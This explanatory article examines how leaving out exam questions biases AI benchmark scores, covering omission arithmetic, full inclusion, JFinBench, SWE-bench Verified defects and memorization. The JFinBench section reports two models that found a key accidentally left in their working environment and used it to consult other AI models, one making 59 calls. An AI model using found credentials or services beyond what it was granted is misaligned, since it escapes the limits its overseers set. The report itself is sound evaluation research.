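# Selection bias in AI benchmarks and the case for using every question from a source exam

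## How an exam becomes a benchmark, and how leaving out questions changes a score

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. Many benchmarks come from exams written for people, such as university entrance papers, medical licensing tests and mathematics competitions. Most of these benchmarks leave out part of the exam. The builders may drop a question because it depends on a diagram they could not convert, because its answer key is faulty, or because it is so easy that every model gets it right.

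A model's published score is its accuracy on the questions the benchmark kept. If the missing questions were harder for that model than the rest, its score is higher than it would have been on the whole exam. If they were harder for one model than for its rival, leaving them out can reverse the two models' ranking. Item selection bias is a systematic difference between results on the items kept and results on the whole source exam. An item is one separately graded question or task, and the source exam is the exam, competition or task collection that supplied it. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, lists "underspecified item selection" first among the faults of current evaluations.

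Item selection bias comes from which questions a benchmark's builders kept. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used "selection bias" for a different bias, a model's preference for certain option labels, such as "A". *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found this preference to be weaker in larger models and under step-by-step prompting.

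### Why builders turn to exams

*JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) is built from six Japanese certification exams in accounting, tax, financial planning and banking, and most of the reasons for using them would apply to other exams too. Experts in the field have already written the questions and designed them to tell levels of human competence apart. The administering bodies publish the papers, and the answer keys are public. The exams also recur, so each edition supplies questions newer than the training data of existing models, which reduces the risk that a model has memorised the answers.

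Some exams also come with human results. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) pairs questions from Japan's national school assessment with the answers of about 900,000 students. Comparing a model with these students works only if both answered the same questions. The national average on the full exam is a poor comparison for a model that was not tested on the questions with diagrams.

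### Where questions drop out

Published exams usually come as PDFs laid out for printing, but a benchmark needs machine-readable questions with gradable answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, counted what they lost in this conversion. They extracted 629,343 items from 13,812 exam papers, covering fifteen years of Taiwan's national examinations for civil servants, licensed professionals and technicians, and they score models on 253,674. The table merges some of their categories.

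| Reason for removal | Items |
|---|---|
| Reprint of an earlier year's question | 265,736 |
| Written in English | 70,386 |
| Wrong answer format (not four-choice, or several options to select) | 18,292 |
| Depends on a missing figure (two passes) | 8,293 |
| Officially voided | 5,430 |
| Already in an earlier benchmark, TMMLU+ | 2,948 |
| Continues a previous question | 2,876 |
| Other defects, such as duplicate options | 1,708 |

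Folding reprints together loses no content. With those set aside, 363,607 items remain, and the benchmark scores about 70% of them.

The true loss is larger than the table shows, because the table starts from items that the software managed to extract. Huang and colleagues discarded 2,002 whole exam papers that their software had parsed incompletely. One of their checks rejected any paper whose printed number of questions differed from the number their program had found. Sugiura and colleagues had the same difficulty, because standard text-extraction tools do not preserve tables, answer forms and figures. They had an image-reading model transcribe every page, and one of them then spent about two hours per exam checking all 321 finished items against the originals. Builders could therefore keep some of the questions they lose at this stage if they put in more labour.

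Some benchmarks leave out questions whose answer format is awkward to grade. *KorMedMCQA-V* (2026), drawn from the Korean medical licensing exam, omits extended-matching questions, in which the candidate must pick a stated number of answers from eight to ten options. It also keeps only questions with images, which benchmarks usually leave out. Sugiura and colleagues point out that an earlier Japanese finance benchmark took only multiple-choice questions, so it never tested tax calculations or essays.

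Removing duplicates can turn into choosing what to test. *INS-ActBench* (2026) collected more than 100,000 items from actuarial exams and kept 12,050. It cited the similarity of many old questions, but it also favoured questions from the most recent five years and questions that require calculation.

The next step is quality filtering, which removes items that reviewers judge wrong, ambiguous or ungradable. For the *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), a set of picture problems for primary-school pupils, three people independently answered every question. The builders dropped 34 questions because the three reached no majority answer or at least two declined to answer. They dropped 10 more for fatal errors such as a corrupted image, leaving 701.

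Difficulty filtering is instead meant to preserve headroom, the gap between the best current score and the maximum, by keeping mainly the questions that chosen models get wrong. Without headroom, strong models all score near the maximum and the benchmark no longer distinguishes them. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave this as their motive for creating *Humanity's Last Exam*, since leading models already exceeded 90% on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

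Items can disappear even after a benchmark is finished, when a run fails. This happens most with software tasks, which need a working computer environment. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. The model edits the code, and automated tests check whether it succeeded. Epoch AI drops 16 of the 500 because they do not run reliably on its machines, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI reported GPT-5's score on 477 tasks, and Anthropic reported Claude Sonnet 3.7's on 489 and later models' on all 500. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a study of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, excludes crashed and interrupted runs, roughly 27% of all trials, before analysing why agents fail.

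Blank responses pose a similar problem. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, recalculates scores using only the 197 of 236 questions for which all 17 models returned some text. Under this rule, a blank from one model removes the question for every model, including those that answered it well.

### The arithmetic of an omission

Take an exam of N items from which a benchmark omits a share f. A model gets a fraction K of the kept items right, and it would get a fraction O of the omitted ones right. K is its kept score. It has (1 − f)NK correct answers on the kept items and fNO on the omitted ones. Adding the two and dividing by N gives the full score, its accuracy on the whole exam:

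Full score = (1 − f)K + fO

Subtracting this from K gives the error:

Kept score − full score = f(K − O)

The error is therefore the product of how much is missing and how differently the model performs on the missing part. If either is zero, there is no error. If O is larger than K, the error is negative and the kept score is too low.

Survey statisticians have long used the same formula for people who do not answer a questionnaire. Bose, of the US National Center for Education Statistics, writes the bias as the nonresponse rate times the expected difference between respondents and nonrespondents. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 specialised studies that found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the measured bias. f alone is therefore a poor guide to bias, since a survey can lose many people without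 harm if they resemble those who stayed, and can still be biased when it loses only a few. Unlike pollsters, benchmark builders can often measure O by running the model on the missing items.

Where they have not, f still limits the possible error. O is between 0 and 1, so the full score must lie between (1 − f)K and (1 − f)K + f. Epoch AI makes this calculation for its 16 missing tasks, which are 3.2% of the total. A model that solved every kept task and no omitted one would have a score 3.2 percentage points too high. The real effect is probably far smaller, since models had solved 11 of the 16 in earlier runs.

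Most readers of a benchmark want to know which of two models is better. For models A and B, omission shifts the gap between them, A's score minus B's, by

f[(K_A − O_A) − (K_B − O_B)]

Leaving out questions can reverse the ranking of two models. In a hypothetical exam of 100 questions, the benchmark's builders omit 20 because they contain diagrams. Model A is good with text but poor with diagrams, while model B handles both almost as well as model A handles text. Model A scores higher on the benchmark, but model B could score higher on the full exam.

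| | 80 kept items | 20 omitted items | All 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 64 right (80%) | 6 right (30%) | 70 right (70%) |
| Model B | 60 right (75%) | 14 right (70%) | 74 right (74%) |

A leads by 5 points on the benchmark, but B leads by 4 on the exam. The formula gives this 9-point shift: 0.2 × [(80 − 30) − (75 − 70)] = 9.

Now suppose that B were just as bad with diagrams and got only 5 of the 20 right, for a full score of 65%. Both models' scores on the kept questions would then be 10 points too high, and A would lead by 5 points on both the benchmark and the exam. An omission that raises two models' scores equally doesn't change the gap between them, so it matters to someone asking whether any model has reached the pass mark, but not to someone who only wants to pick the better model.

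The same algebra shows how large a lead must be before no omission could have reversed it. In the worst case, the leader gets every omitted item wrong and its rival gets every one right, so the leader stays ahead on the full exam only if its lead on the remaining items exceeds f/(1 − f). That threshold is 25 points when 20% of items are missing and 3.3 points for Epoch AI's 3.2%, although the leading models on a benchmark may well be less than 3.3 points apart.

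All this assumes that both models faced the same kept items. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, excludes the same 17 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks from every run. Nine of the 17 need a network connection that the test setup blocks, and *Arctic-SWE* states that counting such tasks as failures "would understate every arm equally". This is nearly right, but if O is zero for every model, each score shrinks by the same proportion, not by the same number of points. A 10-point lead would become 9.7 points even if all 17 tasks counted as failures. When developers drop different tasks, as with the 477 and the 489, f differs between the models, and part of the reported gap may come from the difference between the two lists.

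The formulas also assume that O is meaningful, and much of the disagreement over omissions is about whether it is. If the answer key to an omitted item is wrong, the model gets credit in O for giving the wrong answer, and a full score that includes the item is not obviously better.

### Exclusion before and after seeing the models' answers

Outcome-blind exclusion means removing questions before any model answers them, by a rule that does not depend on those answers. For *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams*, Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad (2026) reviewed all 440 questions in four official exam booklets before querying any model. They removed 7 questions whose text or figure was too ambiguous or incomplete to determine a single correct option.

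Outcome-dependent exclusion removes or reviews items because of how models answered them. Phan and colleagues tested each question submitted to Humanity's Last Exam on leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. (The questions there were new, written by experts for the purpose, but a builder can apply the same rule to an old exam.)

A blind rule keeps the builders from favouring a model, deliberately or not, but it does not make f(K − O) small. In the Iranian exams, 39.5% of the retained questions depend on a figure, and the four models scored between 11 and 29 percentage points lower on those than on the rest. A builder who dropped all the figure questions before seeing any results would still have raised every model's score, some much more than others.

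An outcome-dependent rule can itself cause the error. A filter model's answers decide which questions stay, while a held-out model plays no part in choosing the questions it is tested on. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) describes a filter on a reading test that keeps the questions its filter models miss when they cannot see the passage. Those models' scores without the passage are "low by construction", so for that test the paper reports results from eight held-out models.

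Huang and colleagues also built a second benchmark, about everyday life in Taiwan and not taken from exams. They kept the 1,696 of 2,665 questions that at least one of seven filter models got wrong. All seven answered every omitted question correctly, so O equals 1 for each of them, and each model's score on the kept questions is lower than its score on the full set. Leaving out these questions widens the gap between any two of the seven by a factor of 1/(1 − f), here about 1.6, but cannot reverse their order, provided that the scores come from the same answers used to select the questions. These results may not hold for other models, because the selection rule does not determine their O.

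The two kinds of exclusion are not always clearly separate. Huang and colleagues made their second pass for missing figures after noticing faulty items in low-scoring subjects. Models' answers prompted that search, but the reviewers checked all 148 subjects, not just those where models had done badly.

Builders and critics can take four positions on omissions. The first is full inclusion, which means keeping every item of the source exam, so that f is zero and O is irrelevant. The second is quality filtering, on the grounds that a wrong or ungradable item measures nothing worth knowing and the score is a better measure without it. The third is choosing harder or more informative items, on the grounds that separating strong models matters more than fidelity to the exam. The fourth is allowing any omission, provided the builders disclose enough for an outsider to check how it affected the scores.

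## The case for using every question

Under full inclusion nobody has to estimate how models would have done on a missing part. The practical case for it has five parts:

- The benchmark's builder no longer chooses the questions.
- The benchmark keeps the topics and weights that the examiners chose.
- Every model and every laboratory has the same denominator.
- Readers can compare a model with human pass marks and percentiles, which apply to the whole paper.
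- Anyone who holds the paper can check that nothing is missing.

Several teams test models on complete exams or competitions, but none of those discussed below says it does so to avoid cherry-picking, so the argument here is a reconstruction. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the mathematics platform MathArena, comes closest with its complaint that practitioners fall back on "informal testing on a small set of hand-picked problems". It proposes a platform that its maintainers keep up to date, rather than a rule about complete exams. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), who launched the platform in *MathArena*, chose recurring competitions because a model cannot have trained on problems written after its release. Sugiura and colleagues also wanted fresh questions for JFinBench, as well as answer formats that earlier Japanese finance benchmarks had left out.

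### What counts as every question

Exam bodies sometimes withdraw a question after the exam, so "every question" can mean every question printed, every question the exam body scored, or every question a benchmark's builder can grade. Spain's 2024 entrance exam for medical specialists, for example, had 200 questions and 10 reserves, which replace questions that the health ministry withdraws because of typographical errors, ambiguous wording, or missing or multiple correct answers. The ministry upheld objections to six questions, so only six of the reserves counted.

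| Rule | Questions kept | The six withdrawn questions |
|---|---|---|
| Every printed item | 210 | Stay in, although the ministry no longer stands by their answers |
| Every item the exam body scored | 200 | Go, and six reserves replace them |
| Every gradable item | Depends on the builder | A question with a harmless misprint may stay, and one with no correct answer goes |

In *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance on the 2024 Spanish Competitive Medical Specialty*, Benito, Isla-Jover and colleagues (2026) gave this exam to both models and compared them with a panel of instructors from a school that prepares candidates for it. They left out the withdrawn questions to "approximate the real examination as closely as possible". They also excluded questions with images, which o1 could not read, and so analysed 176 of the 200 scored questions.

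On the five withdrawn text questions, which were reported separately, GPT-4o got all five right, o1 got four and the expert panel got two. After a follow-up prompt ("Are you sure?"), o1 had 164 correct answers out of 176 and the panel had 166, which is not a statistically significant difference. Adding the withdrawn questions would tie them at 168 out of 181. The extra credit for o1 is doubtful, though, since experts can be expected to disagree with the answer key on faulty questions.

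Keeping the questions that the exam body scored seems the most defensible of the three rules. The ministry acted on objections to the exam, not on models' answers, and the benchmark's builder had no say. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) followed the same rule with 24 exams. These had 7,680 question positions, and 7,485 questions remained after the team removed those the exam body had invalidated. The rule still keeps any faulty question that the exam body missed.

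Using every printed question can produce an exam that no candidate took. Vietnam's school-leaving exam in informatics prints six questions of one type, but each candidate answers only the two common questions and the two for their elective stream. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores a model on each stream and averages the two results.

A rule to keep every gradable question still leaves the benchmark's builder some discretion, because which questions are gradable depends on how much grading the builder will pay for. MathArena's team dropped the problems that require a proof or a construction from its version of the February 2026 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), which left 33. But the same team has experts mark proofs from other competitions.

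### How much choice remains

If a benchmark keeps every question that the exam body scored in an exam paper, the builder doesn't choose which of them to include. This prevents honest mistakes as well as favouritism, because a builder cannot easily tell which omissions would be harmless. Human results are a poor guide to which questions models find hard. Cirkel and colleagues compared how difficult students and models found each text question in the two stages of the German exam, and the correlations were only 0.32 and 0.33, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Nguyen and colleagues compared average marks across 18 whole exams and found no significant correlation between the candidates' marks and those of any of the eight models they tested. Candidates did worst in mathematics in 2025, averaging 4.78 out of 10, but the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B got full marks.

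A benchmark builder who uses every question from an exam still chooses the exam and its version. Balunovic and colleagues tried Kangaroo, an international multiple-choice contest for schoolchildren, but left it out because models had already saturated it. MathArena later added the 2025 edition as a test of visual reasoning, presenting each of its 168 problems as a single image. Each country adapts the contest, and the team picked the Albanian version because its pictures were better. A date range can narrow such choices. For example, *CodeElo* (2025), a benchmark of competitive programming, took 387 problems from 54 contests held between 4 May and 4 November 2024.

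Using every question is easiest with the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Each year has two 15-problem exams, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can grade them. MathArena uses all 30 problems from 2026, and *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, uses all 30 from 2025. *USA* also reports results for HMMT "on all 33 problems without any filtering". This is accurate about the benchmark, but MathArena had already filtered the competition's problems.

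### JFinBench

The exams in JFinBench are much harder to convert than AIME. Sugiura and colleagues took the 2026 editions of six Japanese certification exams and turned 267 source problems into 321 separately graded examples. They kept the essays and the answer forms, including forms with about 40 blanks. The last column of the table gives the score of the best model overall, Claude Fable 5, without tools.

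| Exam | Multiple choice | Short answer | Forms and essays | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public accountant, first stage | 93 | – | – | 97.1% |
| Tax accountant | – | – | 40 | 79.4% |
| Financial planning, written test | 50 | 15 | – | 100% |
| Bank counter services | 50 | 16 | – | 100% |
| Nissho bookkeeping | – | 23 | 1 | 100% |
| Zensho bookkeeping | – | 33 | – | 98.0% |

When the image-reading model that transcribes the pages cannot turn a figure into text, it leaves a visible placeholder, so figures are marked "rather than silently dropped". A coding agent then writes a program for each exam that splits the transcript into questions and cuts the figures out of the page. Twelve examples include an image. The human check was necessary because in early passes it caught questions with figures that the agent had built as text only, images that cut off part of a diagram, and conditions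 in a question that the agent had mistaken for answer options.

An early trial included an inheritance-tax question without its image, which contained a family tree and two land plots. Without the image, nobody could work out who the heirs were or what the land was worth. Two models attempting it with a terminal and web access found a password-like key that the researchers had left in the working environment by mistake, and used it to consult other AI models. One of the two, Gemini 3.8 Flash, made 59 calls. Sugiura and colleagues fixed the set-up before collecting their reported results.

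The tax accountant exam is the only one made up entirely of forms and essays, and the only one on which the two leading models score below 96%. A benchmark limited to multiple-choice and short-answer questions would have excluded it. Without this exam, Claude Fable 5's average rises from 95.8% to 99.0%, and its lead over the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, falls from 12.4 points to 8.5. Dropping the exam would therefore have understated how much the best models still get wrong, but it would hardly have changed the order of the 12 models. Only Qwen3.8 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which were 0.4 points apart, would have swapped places.

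JFinBench still involves selection. Sugiura and colleagues required an exam to cover a core area of Japanese finance, to have official question papers and public answer keys, and to have a 2026 edition. This ruled out the exam for securities analysts, whose past questions are not available as official PDFs. They took only the highest level of any exam with several levels, and used the written part of the financial planning test but not the practical part. Sugiura and colleagues also suggest giving up completeness and keeping only the hardest questions from future editions, because the leading models are close to the maximum score.

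### Weights and human pass marks

A benchmark can keep every question from an exam but discard the marks that examiners assigned to each one. JFinBench gives equal weight to each example within an exam and to each of the six exams. Each of the 24 examples in Nissho bookkeeping therefore counts almost four times as much towards the overall score as one of the 93 in the public accountant exam. Within Nissho bookkeeping, the single answer form counts as much as one short answer. These weights are reasonable for comparing models, but the resulting scores do not show whether a model would have passed.

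The Vietnamese exam shows how much the marking scheme can matter. In one part of the exam, each question consists of four statements that the candidate must judge true or false. One correct judgement earns 0.10 marks, two earn 0.25, three earn 0.50, and all four earn 1.00. Proportional credit would give 0.75 for three. In most subjects, four such questions carry 4 of the exam's 10 marks. Nguyen and colleagues applied both methods to the same answers from Qwen3.5-27B to the full 2025 history exam. The model ranked at the 90th percentile of 481,293 candidates with proportional credit and at the 77th with the official scheme.

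A percentile must also compare a mark with those of candidates who sat the same edition of the exam. In economics and law, a mark of 6 out of 10 was higher than the marks of 8% of candidates in 2025 and 74% in 2026. Nguyen and colleagues give percentiles only where they have a complete exam paper, and always relative to the people who sat that paper.

Omitting questions can especially distort results when candidates must pass each topic separately. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (2025), on the exams for chartered financial analysts, takes its pass rules from earlier studies. At Level I, a model must score at least 70% overall and at least 60% in every topic. If a topic has ten questions and a model gets five right, it fails that topic. If the benchmark's builder had dropped two of the questions the model got wrong, it would have scored five out of eight, or 62.5%, and passed.

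Even when a benchmark uses almost every question, an uncertain pass mark can make it unclear whether a model passed. Witherspoon, Aye and Hao (2025), in *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?*, tested ten models on four sample exams from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. They dropped one ordering question because it did not suit their prompt. That left 99 of the 100 questions on that exam, so the omission could shift a score by at most one percentage point. But the association keeps its scoring formula secret, and Witherspoon and colleagues could say only that a pass corresponds to roughly 66–83% of questions correct. On the US privacy law exam, GPT-5 scored 93.4%, a clear pass. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters scored 81.1%, which falls within that range, so it may or may not have passed.

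Researchers can compare models with the average candidate using only part of an exam if they have results for individual questions. Benito and colleagues had 5,066 candidates' answer sheets, so they could calculate the human average, 56.6%, on the same 176 questions the models answered. Cirkel and colleagues did the same with official data on how many students got each German question right. Using every question matters more when the exam body publishes only a pass mark or a distribution of total marks, as in Vietnam.

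Two university mathematics competitions that accepted complete sets of AI solutions came closest to matching human conditions. The organisers of the 2025 Putnam Competition, for undergraduates in North America, took six AI submissions covering all 12 problems. Graders marked them in the second round, alongside the top-scoring human papers and with the same marking guide. The graders knew that the solutions came from AI but not from which model. At the Miklós Schweitzer competition in Hungary, the organisers did not tell the graders that one entry was AI-generated.

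### A shared denominator that outsiders can check

Under full inclusion, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to divide their SWE-bench Verified results by all 500 problems, instead of 477 and 489 respectively. But a fixed denominator requires a policy for failed runs. MathArena's team repeats failed requests until they succeed, and if a model fails too often, they remove the model and keep the problem. Nguyen and colleagues gave no marks for six responses that hit a length limit or were unreadable, and also reported results without the affected questions.

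A published partial list of questions would serve the same purpose, as long as everyone used it. The 33 HMMT problems already work this way. The advantage of the full paper is that the exam body has already fixed the list, so laboratories do not have to agree on one. Scores on the same questions may still not be comparable. *CodeElo* allows a model eight attempts at each problem, and a laboratory that allowed one would probably report a lower score on the same 387 problems.

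Readers can easily check whether a benchmark includes every question when the exam body publishes its papers, because they can count the questions. Sugiura and colleagues are not allowed to redistribute some of their material, so they supply instructions for rebuilding it from the publishers' PDFs, with a digital fingerprint for each example to confirm that the copy is exact. A benchmark's description is not enough to show that it is complete. In *GAOKAO-Eval*, Lei, Liang and colleagues (2024) describe their test, taken from China's university entrance exam, as a "full-paper examination covering all question types and subjects", but they also say that they excluded images from Chinese, mathematics and English and used only the text questions.

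Openness carries a risk, because public questions can end up in training data. Cirkel and colleagues used a restricted set supplied by the German exam body, which lowers that risk but prevents most outsiders from checking the set. *Large Language Models Evaluation of Medical Licensing Examination* used all 600 questions from China's 2023 exam, taking them from internal archives because the exam body had not released them. The paper's appendix includes the questions, but readers have no official version to compare them with.

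### What it costs

Transcription is the most predictable expense. For JFinBench it took two hours per exam, not counting the work of building the software. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) reports that the exam files had no consistent format, so the researchers checked the extracted questions and pulled out the images by hand. This is still cheap compared with commissioning new questions. Balunovic and colleagues note that Humanity's Last Exam needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributors.

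Free answers cost more to grade, and grading them introduces errors. Lei and colleagues employed 54 experienced examiners and still found inconsistent grading. For the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, MathArena's team used three AI judges, then reviewed every solution themselves and found that small flaws in the wording of the marking guides often misled the judges. Sugiura and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to grade every answer that was not multiple choice, and regraded one run with Claude Opus 5.5. Changing the judge moved Claude Fable 5's overall score by only 0.2 points, and no model's by more than 1.7. Leaving out the tax exam would have moved Claude Fable 5's score by 3.2 points, so in this case imperfect grading did less harm than omission would have. However, the two judges could make the same mistakes, and no human examiner regraded the essays.

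When an exam includes images and some models can't read them, researchers have to choose between testing every model and using every question. Only eight of the thirteen models that Cirkel and colleagues tested could read images, so they ran those eight on the full exams and all thirteen on the text questions. Benito and colleagues could have kept the 24 scored image questions and given o1 zero for each. Its score before the follow-up prompt would then have fallen from 92.6% to 81.5%. The lower figure would show how o1 would have done in the actual exam, but it would be a poor measure of the model's medical knowledge.

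Full inclusion is hardest to defend when a model has already trained on some of the questions. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) uses all 135 problems from nine complete AIME exams, but 53 of them overlap with the training data and two more with the validation data. The paper therefore reports results on both the full 135 and the remaining 80. Only two of those 80 are from 2022 and four from 2023, and the paper warns that the scores for those years do not describe the complete competitions. The 80 problems better test whether the model can solve something new, but only the full set allows comparison with people who sat the whole exam.

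## The case for removing defective questions

A benchmark that keeps every question from an exam includes the defective ones. Some have a wrong answer key, so a model loses the mark by answering correctly. Others have two defensible answers but give credit for only one, or don't mention something that the grader requires. Supporters of quality filtering would remove such questions.

Exam bodies already remove defective questions, as they did in Spain and Taiwan, so a benchmark that follows the exam body's final scoring accepts some removals. The remaining dispute is over faulty questions that the exam body missed and tasks that never had an exam body, such as bug reports from software projects. Benchmark builders do not always check for faults themselves. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) surveyed 39 multiple-choice datasets in *BenchMarker* and found that 23% reported no quality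 control.

### How wrong keys limit a score

Suppose that a share w of an exam's answer keys are wrong. Let a be a model's accuracy on the sound questions, and m the share of the wrongly keyed questions on which it happens to give the answer in the key. Then:

Score = (1 − w)a + wm

A perfect model has a = 1 and m = 0, so its score is 1 − w. If 5% of the keys are wrong, it scores 95%, and the benchmark falsely appears to have five points of headroom. A model can score above 95% only by giving wrong answers that match the key. It might do this because it makes the same mistake as the question's author or has memorised the published key.

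Wrong keys can also reverse two models. In this hypothetical exam of 100 questions, five have wrong keys:

| | 95 sound questions | 5 wrongly keyed questions | Published score | Score without the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 0 | 95% | 100% |
| Model B | 93 | 3 | 96% | 97.9% |

Model A answers every question correctly but comes second. In general, if a fraction w of the questions have wrong keys, those keys can reverse a lead of up to w/(1 − w) on the sound questions, or 5.3 percentage points when w is 5%. Mediocre models often differ by more than that, but two models that both answer over 95% of the sound questions correctly differ by less than 5 points. A few wrong keys therefore matter most when ranking the best models.

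Ambiguous questions add noise to scores. If ten questions out of 100 have two equally good answers and a model picks between them at random, luck gives its score a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The gap between two such models has a standard deviation of 2.2 points. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this noise only if the model's choice varies between runs.

### How common defects are

Wrong answer keys can be much more common than 5%. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 whose reference answer was unphysical or incorrect, so a model that answered all 99 correctly would score about 84%. They also found questions with more than one defensible answer. One question, about metal fatigue, requires the solver to assume a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer is based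 on ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that uses it is marked wrong.

The rate may be different for the other 2,400 or so questions, because the 99 are not a random sample. Yeadon and colleagues selected text-only questions that require an exact answer and several steps of reasoning. The rate may also be unusually high for a benchmark, because the builders of Humanity's Last Exam rejected questions that leading models answered correctly, and a question with a wrong answer key is more likely to pass that test.

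Balepur and colleagues looked for a wider range of flaws. Their tool uses language models as judges to find questions that appear online, questions that a model can answer from the options alone by a superficial trick, and breaches of 19 rules that educators use for writing multiple-choice questions. They applied it to up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks. Four came from student exams, and these had fewer writing flaws than those written by crowdworkers or generated by models. However, the judges found more of the exam questions online, between 17% and 45%, compared with at most 6% in seven of the eight other benchmarks.

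These flaws are associated with both lower and higher scores. The table gives the average accuracy of ten models on the four exam-based benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Two or more writing flaws | Fewer writing flaws | Found online | Not found online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 68% | 81% | 74% | 76% |
| ARC (school science) | 86% | 89% | 90% | 87% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 77% | 83% | 85% | 75% |
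| SAT (mathematics) | 74% | 79% | 74% | 79% |

Models did worse on badly written questions in all four benchmarks. In MMLU, they scored ten points higher on questions that were online, as one would expect if they had memorised some of them. Neither comparison proves the cause, because other differences could explain the results. For example, badly written questions may also cover harder material.

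When Balepur and colleagues removed every question with two or more writing flaws from the 12 benchmarks, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third place to first, GPT-5 fell from first to second, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. Gemini 2.5 Pro led by only 0.3 points. When they instead removed the same number of questions at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro still rose to second and Claude 4.5 Sonnet still fell to third, probably because the benchmarks with the most flaws shrank the most. The flaws themselves therefore account for a shift of about one place for each of the three models.

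This result doesn't justify deleting everything that the tool flags. Breaking a writing rule, such as putting numerical options in order or avoiding "none of the above", is much less serious than having a wrong answer key. Every HellaSwag question in the sample broke at least two rules, so a strict filter would remove them all. The judges also make mistakes. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the best single model's agreement with human reviewers on writing flaws was 0.53 for benchmark questions and 0.33 for student exams. The tool is therefore more useful for choosing which questions people should check than for deciding which to delete.

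Before this audit, Gema and colleagues had fixed ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys in MMLU to produce MMLU-Redux. The ten models that Balepur and colleagues tested averaged 81% on MMLU-Redux and 79% on the original. A two-point rise is small for most purposes, but not for comparing models that already score close to the maximum.

### SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case of quality filtering is SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software tasks on which OpenAI and Anthropic used different denominators. The tasks were selected from SWE-bench, where each task comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model does not see the tests that grade its code. The project's developers wrote those tests to check their own solution, so passing them can require details that the issue never mentions. In one task, the model's code must issue a warning in the exact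 words the developers chose in a later discussion.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company, working with the creators of SWE-bench, tried to remove such tasks. It hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three reviewers rating how underspecified each issue was and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any reviewer reported a severe problem. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% in total. About 539 tasks remained. OpenAI selected as many as it could of those that would take a developer more than an hour, and filled the remaining places at random.

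This exclusion was outcome-blind because the reviewers judged the tasks, not any model's answers. GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. By the formula for omissions, these figures imply that GPT-4o could solve roughly 8% of the discarded tasks, so the filter must have removed some feasible ones. OpenAI conceded that the filter was "likely to be overzealous".

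The filter also reduced the share of long tasks. Reviewers estimated that 22.2% of the original tasks would take an hour or more, but only 45 of the final 500 (9%) would take more than an hour. This change does not fully explain why GPT-4o's score doubled, because OpenAI compared tasks of similar estimated difficulty and found that success rates had risen within the difficulty categories too, most clearly in the two easiest. The removal of impossible tasks can explain that rise.

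By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found material problems in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Three reviewers had passed each of those 82 tasks in 2024.

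| Problem | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on details of implementation that the description does not give | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features that the description does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation". The description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another, the original developers fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three, but the description covers only one.

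If these 82 tasks were truly impossible, no model could score more than 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. Later models scored far higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports an average of 96.0% over five runs, or 480 tasks. Even if Claude Opus 5 solved all 418 other tasks every time, it must have passed an average of at least 62 of the 82. OpenAI had called the defective tasks "extremely difficult or impossible" for any model or human, but most of them were possible.

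A model can pass a test with hidden requirements in two ways. It may infer what the developers would have done, such as by following the naming conventions in the surrounding code. Or it may have memorized what they did, because the projects and their fixes are public. OpenAI found evidence of memorization in its GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of these depended on an unstated parameter in Django, a web framework, and the model recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of Django had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's tasks. All three could reproduce parts of a fix or a task description word for word.

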